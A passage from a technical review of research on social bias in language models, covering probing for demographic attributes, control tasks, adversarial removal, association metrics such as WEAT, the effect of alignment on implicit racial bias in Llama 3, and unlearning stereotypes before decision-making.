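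Other experiments suggest that models use partly different components to recognise a group and to stereotype it. In *Measuring Mechanistic Independence*, Shan and Mueller (2025) switched off selected internal features of Gemma-2 9B. This reduced race and gender stereotypes about professions without making the model worse at recognising demographics from names. In *Tracing the Latent Threads*, Hu, Li and Gao (2026) trained probes on three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. The probes were about 75% accurate at identifying which of several racial or ethnic groups a text was about. Reversing the effect of individual neurons that matched the probes' directions changed some biased predictions, but much of the bias remained.

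### Less awareness of race, more implicit bias

Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Aligned but Blind*, argue that a model can become more biased because it represents race *less*. They compared Llama 3 70B before and after alignment, the extra training that makes a model follow instructions and avoid harmful answers. Their 9,232 prompts cover three stereotypes that link Black people with negative traits, guilt and weapons. In an explicit prompt, the model states how far it agrees that "black" is related to "revolver" and "white" to "wallet". In an implicit prompt, it pairs the words itself.

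| Prompts | Before alignment | After alignment | Without bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit: agrees with the stereotype | 49.6% | 8.1% | 0% |
| Implicit: pairs "black" with the negative word | 64.1% | 91.4% | 50% |

Alignment nearly eliminated explicit bias but sharply increased implicit bias. Sun and colleagues attribute this to the double meaning of "black" and "white". They argue that the aligned model avoids the stereotype only when it represents these words as races, because only then does it detect a sensitive subject. The results with less ambiguous wording fit this account. Implicit bias in the aligned model was 93.6% when the prompts made clear that the words were colours, almost the same as with the ambiguous wording, but fell to 38.5% when the prompts used names such as DeShawn and Jake.

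To examine the representations, the researchers turned to the smaller Llama 3 8B and used activation patching, which copies a vector from one run of a model into another:

1. They ran the model on an implicit prompt and stored its vectors for "black" and "white" at each layer.
2. They gave it a second prompt, which asks whether a masked word refers to race or colour, and recorded the probability of each answer.
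3. They replaced the masked word's vector with a stored one and recorded the probabilities again.
4. They averaged the changes over all layers and subtracted the change for "race" from the change for "color".

A positive score means that the stored vectors make the model favour colour, and a negative score means that they make it favour race.

| Words in the implicit prompt | Before alignment | After alignment |
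|---|---|---|
| "Black" and "white" | −0.022 | 0.188 |
| The same words, marked as colours | −0.022 | 0.189 |
| Names | −0.038 | −0.345 |

After alignment, the model treated the ambiguous words almost exactly like words marked as colours. Its score for names shows that it could still represent race. When asked to describe its own vectors in words, the aligned model gave 74.4% fewer descriptions involving race than the unaligned one.

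Sun and colleagues then tried to increase the aligned 8B model's awareness of race. They replaced its vectors for "black" and "white" with vectors taken from the phrase "Race: black and white". Implicit bias fell from 97.3% to 71.2%, and replacements in early layers worked best. They also fine-tuned the model on 431 examples in which ambiguous questions about "black" and "white" receive answers about race. Fine-tuning only the first 20 layers lowered implicit bias to 42.3% and explicit bias from 61.1% to 11.5%.

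The replacement experiment is the best evidence for the proposed cause, because it changes the model's representation of the two words without changing the prompt. But implicit bias stayed well above 50%, so the missing awareness of race explains at most part of the bias. The fine-tuning experiment is harder to interpret because its examples include statements about discrimination at work, so the model may have learned to discuss unfairness as well as to treat the words as races.

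The large reduction in explicit bias was in the 70B model, but all the patching and intervention results come from the 8B model, which still gave biased answers to 61.1% of explicit prompts after alignment. The explanation depends on safeguards against explicit bias, but these were evidently weak in the 8B model, and the researchers did not observe them directly in either model.

It is also debatable whether the implicit prompts measure racial bias if the model reads "black" as a colour. Revolvers are often black, and English uses the colour to symbolise bad things. Sun and colleagues count an association as biased whenever someone could plausibly understand it as racial. Under a narrower definition, their result would show that alignment changed how the model interprets two ambiguous words, and that the model has strong associations with the colours. Sun and colleagues caution against generalising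 beyond this pair of words and the Llama 3 models.

Patching tests which meaning the model itself favours, so the study did not measure whether race can be decoded from the aligned model's vectors. A separately trained probe might still find it there. If the explanation is right, debiasing the model by erasing race from these representations would remove the information it needs to detect a stereotype.

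### Probing for the answer instead of the attribute

A probe can also predict what the model is about to answer. In *Mechanics of Bias and Reasoning*, Pearman, Osborne and colleagues (2026) used such probes to study chain-of-thought prompting, in which the user asks a model to reason in writing before it answers. They tested five models on four sets of ambiguous questions about gender. Each question has a stereotypical answer, an anti-stereotypical one, and "unknown", which is always correct.

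Reasoning did not reliably reduce bias. On BBQ, one of the question sets, it raised the share of "unknown" answers from 43% to 76% for Llama 3 8B. On StereoSet, it lowered the share from 82% to 75% for Qwen2.5 7B. QwQ, a model trained to reason, chose "unknown" for 64% of the StereoSet questions with or without written reasoning, but written reasoning raised its preference for stereotypical over anti-stereotypical answers from 0.35 to 0.70, on a scale with a maximum of 1.

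The researchers then trained small neural networks on the models' representations to predict which of the three answers the model would choose. Most of these probes agreed closely with the model's choice, except in the earliest layers. Written reasoning generally lowered this agreement for Qwen2.5 7B and QwQ but raised it for Qwen2.5 32B. Pearman and colleagues conclude that gender bias remains in the representations and that reasoning corrects it only superficially.

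The probes do not establish this. A model computes its answer from its representations, so a good probe should predict that answer whether the model is biased or fair. If the model has already concluded in its written reasoning that nobody can tell, the probe only has to detect that conclusion. A model that gave stereotypical answers to half of the questions and "unknown" to the rest could be just as predictable as one that split its answers evenly between "unknown" and the anti-stereotype. Pearman and colleagues also acknowledge that overlap between training and test data may have inflated the probes' scores. They excluded Qwen2.5 32B on two question sets because it almost always answered "unknown".

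A probe that predicts the model's answer, unlike a probe for gender, measures something close to the behaviour itself, so its high accuracy is not evidence that decodable gender leads to bias. It could be useful for monitoring if it detects a stereotypical answer before the model gives it.

### Whether internal and external changes go together

Developers often fine-tune an existing chat model and want to know whether this has made it more biased. In *Reference-Based Bias Detection in LLMs via Relative Representations of Hidden States*, Jeliński, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) tested whether changes in the model's representations can reveal an increase in bias. Fine-tuning shifts a model's whole vector space, so comparing the old and new vectors directly can be misleading. The researchers instead describe each sentence by its similarity to 1,000 fixed reference sentences, which gives every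 version of the model the same coordinate system.

In these coordinates, they take sentences about a social group and measure their average distance from negative sentences, such as "This person is unreliable", and from positive ones. The bias shift is

$$\Delta B = (d_{\text{negative}} - d_{\text{positive}})_{\text{after}} - (d_{\text{negative}} - d_{\text{positive}})_{\text{before}}$$

A negative ΔB means that the group has moved towards the negative sentences.

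The researchers fine-tuned Mistral, Llama and Gemma models once on harmless data and once on harmful data, then blended the two resulting versions in five proportions, giving seven versions of each model that ranged from safe to harmful. They compared ΔB with changes on three tests of the models' outputs, for both full fine-tuning and LoRA, which changes far fewer parameters and needs fewer computing resources. The correlation was significant in 15 of the 18 combinations of model, test and fine-tuning method, and reached −0.84 for Llama on a test of agreement with stereotypes. Correlations for Gemma were much weaker, from −0.04 to −0.37. Computing ΔB takes about three minutes per model, while the output tests take between 9 minutes and two and a half hours.

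The design favours a high correlation, because the versions of each model lie between one safe and one harmful endpoint. Any internal quantity that changes steadily between the endpoints will correlate with bias, whatever it measures. A partial check used a score of how far the representations had moved in any direction. For Llama, on a test of harmful responses, this score distinguished the more biased versions with an AUROC of 0.86, against 0.96 for ΔB. The size of the movement is therefore quite informative on its own, though its direction adds information. Ordinary fine-tuning, without deliberately added harmful data, would be a harder test.

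ΔB measures association, not decodability. A probe might identify the group in a sentence equally well in all seven versions while the group's associations became steadily worse. Orgad and colleagues found that an association score, CEAT, was a poor guide to differences between debiased models. Jeliński and colleagues' results suggest that such scores can work better when they track changes from a known starting point. Jeliński and colleagues do not claim, however, that the shift in the representations causes the shift in behaviour.

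## How the choice of probe changes the answer

A decodability score depends on the probe and the data as well as the model, so two studies can correctly report very different scores for the same model.

### Control tasks

Voita and Titov's probe learned random tags by memorising which word carried which, and a probe may succeed on a real property in the same way. Hewitt and Liang (2019) introduced the random tags in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* to check for memorisation. Their probes used ELMo's representations to predict which of 45 part-of-speech tags each word had. In the control task, the probes predicted a tag assigned at random to each word in the vocabulary. Selectivity is accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

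| Probe | Part of speech | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large hidden layer raised accuracy by 0.1 points on the real task and by more than 20 on the random one. Shrinking it restored much of the selectivity with almost no loss of accuracy on the real task. Dropout, then the most popular way to limit probe complexity, did not reliably improve selectivity. Nonlinear probes were still more accurate on a harder task, predicting which other word each word depends on grammatically (92.3% against 89.0%), so simpler probes may be unable to extract some of that information.

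Accuracy on random tags also depends on the representation being probed. The linear probe scored 71.2% on ELMo's first layer, 65.2% on its second and 75.7% on an untrained network, presumably because individual words are easiest to recognise in the untrained one. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) disputes the assumption that only the probe can learn a control task. Its method reached 74.5% on random tags, which would make it the least selective of those compared, although another test in the paper suggested the opposite. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, describes control accuracy as a baseline for how easily a probe can extract random patterns from a representation.

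In research on gender, the risk of memorisation is greatest when the data contain few distinct items, such as the 40 occupations in WinoBias. With biographies, the greater risk is that the probe relies on occupation. A control task from *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) could be adapted to check for this. The paper probed representations from different points in a model's written reasoning, where position alone partly predicted the label. It shuffled the true labels among representations at the same position, so the control probe could learn only the effect of position. Shuffling gender labels among people with the same occupation would similarly show how much of a probe's accuracy comes from occupation alone.

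### Accuracy near its ceiling

Accuracy becomes less informative as it approaches 100%. If a probe's confidence always equals its accuracy, its code takes 0.47 bits per label at 90%, 0.08 at 99% and 0.01 at 99.9%. Going from 99% to 99.9% adds less than a point of accuracy but shortens the code to a seventh of its length. Compression is the length of the uniform code divided by the length of the probe's code, and it rises from 12 to 88 over the same step if we ignore the cost of the early examples.

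In an experiment by Voita and Titov, probes on ELMo's first and second layers predicted parts of speech with nearly the same accuracy (97.5% and 97.3%), but compression differed more (53.1 and 44.3). The debiased models that Mendelson and Belinkov trained on MNLI show the same effect. Probes detected overlap with 90.9% to 93.6% accuracy, while compression ranged from 3.6 to 4.9. Two of the models also ranked differently on the two measures, as confidence regularisation had lower accuracy than jointly trained focal loss with shortcut features (92.3% versus 92.6%) but higher compression (4.6 versus 4.0).

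Compression and selectivity can also disagree. Compression measures how easily a probe can extract a property, and selectivity measures how much better the probe predicts that property than an arbitrary one. In Voita and Titov's experiment, compression is higher for the first layer, but selectivity is higher for the second (7.9 points against 5.6) because random tags are harder to learn from the second layer. Ease of extraction is usually more relevant to fairness, since a classification layer trained on biased data can use gender information whether or not the encoder represents gender as such.

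### A failed adversary and a fresh attacker

In *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, a well-known warning against trusting a single probe, Elazar and Goldberg (2018) trained networks on tweets to predict either sentiment or whether the tweet mentioned another user. They used adversarial training to hide the writer's race (inferred from dialect), gender or age from one classifier, the adversary. They then froze the encoder and trained a new attacker with the same architecture on the same tweets. Chance accuracy was always 50%. The table gives the adversary's distance from 50%, because an accuracy below 50% is as informative as one equally far above it if every guess is reversed.

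| Task | Attribute | Leakage without adversarial training | Adversary's distance from 50% | Leakage to the new attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | Race | 64.5% | 1.0 | 56.0% |
| Mentions | Race | 71.5% | 3.9 | 63.1% |
| Mentions | Gender | 60.1% | 0.5 | 58.5% |
| Mentions | Age | 59.4% | 0.4 | 57.3% |

Adversarial training removed some information, but far less than the adversary's failure suggested. For race and sentiment, the earlier formula would cap the gap in positive rates at 2 points based on the adversary's result, but the attacker's result shows that the true cap is at least 12. The results probably differ because the encoder keeps changing while the adversary trains, whereas the attacker can train on a fixed representation for as long as necessary.

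The attacker did even better, at 59.7%, on tweets not used in the adversarial training. Elazar and Goldberg tried larger adversaries, heavier penalties and up to ten adversaries at once, but no method removed all the leakage. Five adversaries reduced the leakage of race from the sentiment model to 54.8%, and with ten the network could no longer learn the task.

Barrett, Kementchedjhieva, Elazar and colleagues repeated the gender and age experiments in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes Revisited* (2019). After adversarial training, attackers still identified both attributes with 53% to 54% accuracy in tweets by people absent from the training data. But when the researchers applied the same attackers to other collections of text, accuracy mostly fell to about chance, even without adversarial training. The age attacker scored 67.9% on the original collection and no more than 51.0%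 on blogs, hotel reviews and other social media.

Barrett and colleagues concluded that the attackers had learned correlations specific to one sample, which would not bias the model's decisions on new data. Their evidence supports the claim about correlations better than the claim about bias. They did not train new attackers on the other collections, so those representations may reveal age in a different way. One attacker did transfer, identifying age in blogs with 55.1% accuracy after adversarial training. They also did not retest race, which had leaked the most.

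In *Diverse Adversaries for Mitigating Bias in Training*, Han, Baldwin and Cohn (2021) tested a sentiment task with skewed training data, using race inferred from dialect as the protected attribute. They used a linear attacker to measure leakage from the last hidden layer and from the model's output scores.

| Method | Leakage, hidden layer | Leakage, output | TPR gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
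| Standard training | 85.6% | 70.1% | 31.8 |
| Null-space projection | 66.6% | 66.2% | 25.1 |
| One adversary | 84.3% | 61.5% | 13.0 |
| Several adversaries | 85.3% | 63.2% | 12.0 |
| Several adversaries, made to differ | 84.5% | 61.1% | 8.4 |

Null-space projection was by far the best method when leakage was measured at the hidden layer, where adversarial training had almost no effect. Adversarial training did better at the output and also reduced the TPR gap much more. Han and colleagues attribute part of the remaining leakage to the underlying encoder, which they kept fixed. Outside language, *Age Predictors Through the Lens of Generalization, Bias Mitigation, and Interpretability* (2026) also reports that a classifier trained afterwards could recover attributes that adversarial training had only partly suppressed.

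Output leakage tracks the gap closely partly because the two are arithmetically related. With standard training, the gaps for happy and sad tweets were 31.8 and 48.4 points, an average of 40.1. On a balanced test set, guessing the dialect from the predicted sentiment alone would therefore be right 70.1% of the time, which equals the reported output leakage. An attacker that receives only the output thus measures something very close to bias itself, while one that receives the hidden layer also detects information that the model never uses.

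### Linear probes, nonlinear probes and layers

The right probe depends on the claim it is meant to support. A guarantee of fairness requires the best possible probe, which may not be linear. A linear probe is better for estimating what a linear classification layer could pick up.

With little data, a more flexible probe can also be less accurate. Hai and Li (2026), in *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?*, compared probes on six models: four sizes of GPT-2, BERT, and Qwen2.5 7B. In each of 72 settings, they used 300 sentences to predict gender, race, religion or age. The linear probe did significantly better than chance in 69 settings, a small neural network in 53, and a support vector machine with a nonlinear kernel in 46. A nonlinear probe's failure is therefore not necessarily stronger evidence than a linear probe's failure that a representation does not encode the attribute.

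Hai and Li also probed every layer of BERT and the smallest GPT-2. When only 30% of the sentences mentioned the attribute, the last layer was never the best. The best layer scored 0.9 to 6.0 AUROC points higher, and in five of eight cases it was the first or second layer. This makes sense if the probe is detecting individual words, since early layers stay closest to the words. Picking the highest-scoring layer helps to detect an attribute, but it may overstate how much of the attribute reaches the decision, because a classification layer normally receives the last layer's output.

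Studies also differ in which vector they probe within a layer. Hai and Li averaged the vectors of all the words in a sentence, whereas Orgad and colleagues probed a single vector. An average can contain gender information missing from the one vector a classifier receives, but it can also dilute a signal carried by only one word.

### Texts that do not mention the attribute

Researchers often probe pairs of sentences such as "The man works as a nurse" and "The woman works as a nurse". These sentences all contain a demographic marker, whereas most ordinary text does not. Hai and Li worked out how the best possible AUROC depends on α, the share of texts that contain a marker.

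In their model, the representations of marked texts form two normally distributed clusters, one for each group. The separation s is the distance between the clusters' averages, measured in units of the spread within each cluster. Unmarked texts form a third cluster halfway between them and contain no information about the group. The AUROC is the chance that a probe ranks two random texts, one from each group, in the right order:

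- With probability α², both texts are marked. Their average scores differ by s, and the probe ranks them correctly with probability Φ(s/√2), where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. The √2 appears because both scores vary.
- With probability 2α(1 − α), only one is marked. The averages differ by s/2, so the probability is Φ(s/(2√2)).
- With probability (1 − α)², neither is marked, and the probe can only guess.

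Adding these up gives

$$\text{best AUROC} = \alpha^2\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{s}{\sqrt{2}}\right) + 2\alpha(1-\alpha)\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{s}{2\sqrt{2}}\right) + \frac{(1-\alpha)^2}{2}$$

For s = 8, a separation close to the smallest that Hai and Li measured on such template sentences, the results are:

| Share of marked texts | Both marked | One marked | Neither marked | Best AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
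| 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 1.00 |
| 30% | 9% | 42% | 49% | 0.75 |
| 10% | 1% | 18% | 81% | 0.59 |

The model is the same in all three rows. Under these assumptions, no nonlinear probe can do better, because the texts do not contain the information it would need. The formula also shows that fully marked sentences cannot be used to rank models, because a separation of 4 already gives an AUROC of 0.998 and a separation of 40 can add only 0.002.

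### Too little data to find anything

A low score on sparsely marked text may be indistinguishable from chance. If a probe's scores are unrelated to the attribute, its AUROC on n test texts, half from each group, averages 0.5 with a standard deviation of about 1/√(3n). To have an 80% chance of detecting a real signal with a 5% risk of a false alarm, a study needs

$$\text{best AUROC} - 0.5 \ge \frac{1.64 + 0.84}{\sqrt{3n}}$$

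With s = 8, this requires about 30 test texts if 30% are marked, 230 if 10% are, 875 if 5% are and 5,300 if 2% are. With fewer texts, a result near 0.5 is not evidence that the model lacks the information. Hai and Li recommend reporting such an audit as "underpowered", not as a finding that the model is unbiased.

These numbers are for the best possible probe. In Hai and Li's simulations, a trained probe detected the signal half of the time only when markers were 2 to 2.5 times as common as the formula requires. When markers are rare, the required number of texts grows with the inverse square of α, so a trained probe would need roughly four to six times as many texts.

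Reusing data can cause the opposite error, a false alarm. Hai and Li repeated cross-validation, which rotates the texts used for testing, five times on the same sentences. On data with no signal, treating the five results as independent produced false alarms in 22% to 37% of tests instead of 5%. They corrected this by assuming a standard deviation 1.4 times as large as the formula gives.

### The test on six models

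Hai and Li tested the formula on all six models with gender, race, religion and age. They mixed marked sentences with neutral ones such as "The person works as a nurse", to which they gave random group labels. With only marked sentences, the AUROC was 1.000 in all 24 combinations of model and attribute, although the estimated separation ranged from 8 to 40. With 30% marked, the AUROC fell to between 0.67 and 0.73, somewhat below the predicted maximum of about 0.75. Across nine values of α, the share of marked sentences, the formula's average error was 0.015 in the median combination and 0.048 in the worst.

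This is good evidence that sparse markers lower a probe's score by about the predicted amount. It is weaker evidence for the role of s, because above a separation of about 6.6 the formula gives almost the same curve whatever s is. The random labels also guaranteed that neutral sentences carried no information about the group, as the theory assumes.

Real text may not meet that assumption. Hai and Li took a probe trained to distinguish sentences about men from sentences about women and applied it to neutral sentences about 16 occupations. The probe separated stereotypically male occupations from stereotypically female ones with an AUROC of 0.69 to 0.87, depending on the model. When they let the labels of neutral sentences partly follow these stereotypes, the AUROC levelled off at 0.64 to 0.69 as markers became rare, instead of approaching 0.5.

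Probes trained directly on the neutral sentences to predict the stereotype reached an AUROC of 1.000 in every model. However, the same 16 occupations appeared in the training and test data in different sentence templates, so a probe could memorise a label for each occupation. A control task with random labels would have been useful for checking this, and the probe would probably have done equally well on it.

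Template sentences also exaggerate separation. When Hai and Li had a language model paraphrase them, the estimated separation fell by about half or more, including from 8.3 to 2.8 for gender in Qwen2.5 7B. The AUROC on marked sentences barely changed, staying at 0.98 or higher.

On marked sentences, the classifiers that the paper's title calls "bias probes" detect the difference between words such as "man" and "woman". Any model that can resolve a pronoun needs to represent that difference. The probes can score perfectly on a model that treats people equally, because the formula for the score doesn't include the model's decisions. Hai and Li acknowledge that detecting markers is evidence about representations, not harm. Leakage into neutral sentences is closer to a stereotype, but it is still not unequal treatment.

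### What a study needs to report

For another researcher to compare a decodability score with their own, a study needs to state:

- the attribute and the source of its labels, for example a person's pronouns, a dialect classifier or labour statistics;
- the layer and the vector, and whether the model's own classification layer receives that vector;
- the type and size of the probe, how the researchers chose its settings, and, after any debiasing, whether they trained a new probe;
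- the number of training and test texts, the share that mention the attribute, and whether authors, templates or occupations overlap between training and test data;
- the balance of groups overall and within each true label;
- the scores of always guessing the larger group, of a network with random weights and, where memorisation is possible, of a control task;
- the variation between training runs and, for a null result, the smallest signal that the test could have detected.

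Compression also needs to be reported with the size of the dataset, because the early blocks, which take more bits per label to encode, matter less as the data grow. In the earlier example with 1,600 biographies, model B had a compression of 1.21. Adding another 1,600, which the probe would encode at its final accuracy of 90%, raises this to 1.54 without any change to the model.

The unit of code length can also affect compression scores. Mendelson and Belinkov report a compression of 1.4 for a BERT with random weights, on which the probe detected overlap with only 59.7% accuracy. If a probe's confidence matches its accuracy, its compression at that accuracy can be at most 1.24, which it reaches by being certain about 19% of the examples and guessing the rest. The reported compression and accuracy come from different portions of the data, which may explain some of the discrepancy. Compression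 is a ratio of two code lengths, and another possible explanation is that one is in bits and the other in nats, a unit 1.44 times as large. A probe that had learned nothing would then score 1.44 instead of 1. This mismatch would not affect comparisons within the paper, but its scores would not be comparable with those of a study that used bits for both.

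## How the definition of bias changes the answer

Two studies can run the same probe on the same model and still disagree about whether the result indicates bias, because researchers use that word for at least three properties:

- Decodability means that a probe can predict a protected attribute.
- Association means that the model links a group with a stereotype, for example by placing the vector for "woman" closer to "family" than the vector for "man".
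- Unequal output means that the model's predictions differ between groups, for example in a TPR gap.

A model can have one of these properties without the others. A probe can decode gender from any model that can resolve pronouns, even one without stereotypes. A model that associates women with family may never use that association when it classifies a surgeon's biography.

### Reducing an association score without hiding gender

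In *Lipstick on a Pig*, Gonen and Goldberg (2019) found that gender could still be decoded from word embeddings, which give each word one fixed vector, after debiasing had reduced the words' measured gender association. Earlier researchers had measured this association by a word's position along the direction from "she" to "he", and had developed methods to reduce the score for words such as "nurse". Hard debiasing removes the direction from trained vectors. GN-GloVe trains new vectors that concentrate gender information in one coordinate, which users can then drop.

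Gonen and Goldberg took the 5,000 words with the strongest gender associations before debiasing, half male and half female. They trained a classifier on 1,000 of these words to predict which half a word came from, and tested it on the rest. They also clustered the 1,000 most strongly associated words into two groups without using labels, and checked how well the groups matched the original associations.

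| Method | Classifier, before | Classifier, after | Clusters, before | Clusters, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard debiasing | 98.3% | 88.9% | 99.9% | 92.5% |
| GN-GloVe | 98.7% | 96.5% | 100% | 85.6% |

Debiasing moves "nurse" relative to "he" and "she", but leaves it close to "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher". A classifier can therefore still predict a word's gender stereotype from its neighbours. Gonen and Goldberg also ran WEAT with first names instead of "he" and "she", and found that women's names were still associated with family and the arts after debiasing.

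The label in this experiment is a word's earlier association score, not anyone's gender. The most strongly associated words include "breastfeeding" and "bra" on one side and "training camp" and "journeyman" on the other, and any useful embedding has to separate such topics. The experiment shows that a stereotype can still be decoded when the score along one direction is low. It does not test whether a system using the embeddings would treat women and men differently, although Gonen and Goldberg warn that a résumé classifier could pick up the remaining cues.

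### Association scores and bias on tasks

Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020), in *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*, compared association with unequal output and did not measure decodability. They made word embeddings more or less stereotyped by removing sentences from the training text or by adjusting the vectors after training. They used these embeddings to train hundreds of systems for coreference resolution in English and hate speech detection in English and Spanish. For each system, they compared the embeddings' WEAT score with the system's gaps in precision and recall.

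No correlation held across all tasks, languages and types of embedding. In coreference resolution, the correlation was moderately positive for word2vec embeddings but absent for fastText, which builds each word's vector partly from fragments it shares with other words. In English hate speech detection, WEAT correlated positively with the recall gap when the researchers moved the vectors and negatively when they changed the training text, so the pooled data showed no relationship.

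Katô and Miyao (2024), in *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings*, objected that the two kinds of metric had measured different stereotypes. The standard WEAT lists contrast careers, maths and science with family and the arts, whereas WinoBias concerns occupations such as physician and secretary. They repeated the English experiments with 45 embeddings, taking the WEAT words from the test data, and added a comparison between tweets in African American and White-sounding English. They again measured association and output rather than decodability.

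| Task | Correlation with WEAT, standard words | Correlation with WEAT, words from the task |
|---|---|---|
| Coreference (WinoBias) | −0.22 to 0.11 | 0.83 to 0.91 |
| Hate speech, gender of the target | −0.25 to 0.24 | −0.14 to 0.33 |
| Hate speech, dialect of the tweet | −0.17 to 0.08 | −0.23 to 0.24 |

The contrast on WinoBias is striking, but the researchers changed both the words in the WEAT test and the related words they used to make the embeddings more or less stereotyped. With the matched words, they moved occupations towards or away from "he" and "she", then measured both WEAT and coreference on those occupations. With the standard words, they altered associations with careers, family, science and the arts, which may have had little effect on how the coreference systems treated occupations such as secretary. The high correlations show that strengthening a stereotype in an embedding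 increases both measures, but not that WEAT could rank embeddings that had not been manipulated this way. Even at a WEAT score of zero, the coreference system had an F1 difference of about 10 points.

In hate speech detection, the choice of output metric may hide part of the link between embedding bias and biased output. If an embedding associates African American English with hatefulness, the system should label more tweets in that dialect as hateful. The added false positives lower precision for the dialect while recall rises, so F1 may hardly change. All eight correlations of matched WEAT scores with precision and recall gaps had the expected sign, but only one was significant. Katô and Miyao suggest that WEAT works better for coreference because WinoBias tests whether a system links an occupation to a pronoun, which is nearly the same association that WEAT measures. A tweet's hatefulness,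 by contrast, depends on the whole sentence.

Matching the two metrics also had mixed results in newer language models. In *On the Intrinsic and Extrinsic Fairness Evaluation Metrics for Contextualized Language Representations* (2022), Cao, Pruksachatkun and colleagues compared 19 models, including versions of BERT and GPT-2, without measuring decodability. They correlated two association scores with four measures of toxicity or sentiment, separately for gender, race and religion. The 24 correlations ranged from −0.58 to 0.73, and few were significantly positive.

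CEAT, one of the association scores, used pleasant and unpleasant words. When Cao and colleagues replaced these with toxic and non-toxic words, eight of its nine correlations with toxicity measures rose. For gender in model-generated text, the correlation rose from 0.21 to 0.91, but only 12 of the models were suitable for that test, and the corresponding correlation for race stayed at 0.41. Making two stereotype metrics cover the same racial groups raised their correlation only from −0.08 to 0.19, which was not significant.

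The output measures were also unstable. In a small test with GPT-2, the share of sentences classified as negative rose from 4.6% to 15.6% when the temperature, which controls how random the generated text is, increased from 0.5 to 1.0. A weak correlation can therefore come from noise in the output metric as well as from a flaw in the association score.

### The people described and the people who write

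Definitions of bias also differ in who is supposed to benefit. WinoBias varies the gender of the person in the sentence, but a speech or writing tool can also work worse for some of its users. *On the Independence of Association Bias and Empirical Fairness in Language Models* (Cabello, Jørgensen and Søgaard, 2023) defines fairness as equal performance for users from different groups, and uses a thought experiment to show that fairness in this sense can be independent of association bias.

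Suppose people in the north, south, east and west write one-word messages, and a model classifies each message as negative, positive or neutral. In every group, half of the messages are negative, a quarter positive and a quarter neutral. Half of each group's negative messages name another group. Southerners write "northern", northerners write "eastern", easterners write "western" and westerners write "southern". The model learns to associate all four groups with negative sentiment, but it classifies everyone's messages correctly.

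A developer now debiases the word "northern" so that it no longer points to any label. This doesn't help northerners, the group the word describes, because they never write it. It may hurt southerners, because a quarter of their messages consist of that word. If the model guesses among the three labels for those messages, its accuracy for southerners falls from 100% to 83%. If it defaults to the most common label, negative, nobody's results change.

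Debiasing would help that group only if its members used words about themselves more often than outsiders do, or used them differently. Cabello and colleagues cite evidence that this is often false, though reclaimed slurs are an exception. Democrats on Twitter mention Trump and the Republican Party more than Republicans do, and the names of male pop stars are among the best clues that a Chinese social media user is a young woman.

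The thought experiment proves that association and fairness can be independent, but it leaves open whether they usually are. To test this, Cabello and colleagues calculated three association scores for 13 models, using "he", "she" and 60 occupations. They compared these scores with two measures of the gap between how well the models' guesses for a missing word match men's choices and how well they match women's. They report only the sign of each correlation and conclude that the metrics are uncorrelated.

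Correlations calculated from the sizes of the published scores are between −0.15 and 0.19 for five of the six pairs. The sixth, between one version of WEAT and a gap based on how highly the model ranks the human answer, is 0.61. With 13 models, that would be significant in a single test but not after correcting for six tests. The data provide little evidence of a general link, but there are too few models to rule one out. Cabello and colleagues did not measure decodability either. Their claim that decodability is also unrelated to fairness relies on Shen and colleagues' comparison of training methods.

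### A strong link under prompting

More recent work on chat models has found much higher correlations. Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues (2025), in *Bias after Prompting*, argue that earlier studies missed the link partly because they used different metrics inside and outside the model. They tested two sizes of Llama 3, Falcon 40B and Mistral 7B on WinoBias with the same metric throughout. They measured how much more often a model chooses each of 40 occupations when the sentence contains "he" than when it contains "she". They calculated this once from the probabilities of the two possible continuations, calling the result intrinsic bias, and again from answers to multiple-choice prompts.

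The correlation between the two was at least 0.94 for every model. On questions about other attributes, the lowest correlation for any model ranged from 0.42 for nationality to 0.99 for socioeconomic status. But both measurements come from the model's outputs, so the study does not test decodability or associations between vectors. It shows that a model's preferences persist when the format of the question changes.

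These correlations compare occupations within one model, not more biased models with less biased ones, so they can stay high even if prompting greatly reduces bias. A simple prompt lowered Llama 3 70B's average bias from 22.0 to 9.9 percentage points. Llama 3 8B's average bias was 27.8 points with the simple prompt and 15.1 with a prompt containing 100 examples that contradicted stereotypes, mostly about the occupations with the strongest bias. The correlation with intrinsic bias was still 0.91. "Bias transfer" in this study means that the same occupations remain stereotyped in the same direction. Across the four models, average intrinsic bias correlates at 0.85 with average bias after a prompt with a few examples, but this is not statistically significant with so few models.

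### Unlearning an association

Changing an association and then measuring decisions gives stronger evidence than a correlation does. Arzaghi, Dehghanpour Farashah and colleagues (2025), in *Let's Unlearn Stereotypes Before Decision-Making*, did this with versions of Llama, Gemma and Phi. They used questions such as "Who often has difficulty paying back their loan?", with "women" and "men" as the possible answers. The association gap is the difference between the probabilities of the two answers after scaling them to add up to 1.

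The training objective lowers the probability of the stereotypical answer, raises that of the other answer and penalises any difference between the two. Another term keeps the model's behaviour on neutral prompts close to the original. The penalty on the difference matters because ordinary unlearning reversed the stereotype in Gemma, which then assigned a probability of nearly 1 to whichever answer, "men" or "women", went against the stereotype.

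The researchers then trained the models to predict employment, income and credit risk from descriptions of people. The table gives the association gap and the equalized-odds gap between women and men, before and after unlearning:

| Model | Association gap | Employment | Income | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.560 → 0.059 | 0.275 → 0.265 | 0.300 → 0.280 | 0.130 → 0.240 |
| Gemma | 0.614 → 0.092 | 0.258 → 0.244 | 0.315 → 0.280 | 0.221 → 0.167 |
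| Phi | 0.418 → 0.029 | 0.318 → 0.288 | 0.399 → 0.362 | 0.214 → 0.109 |

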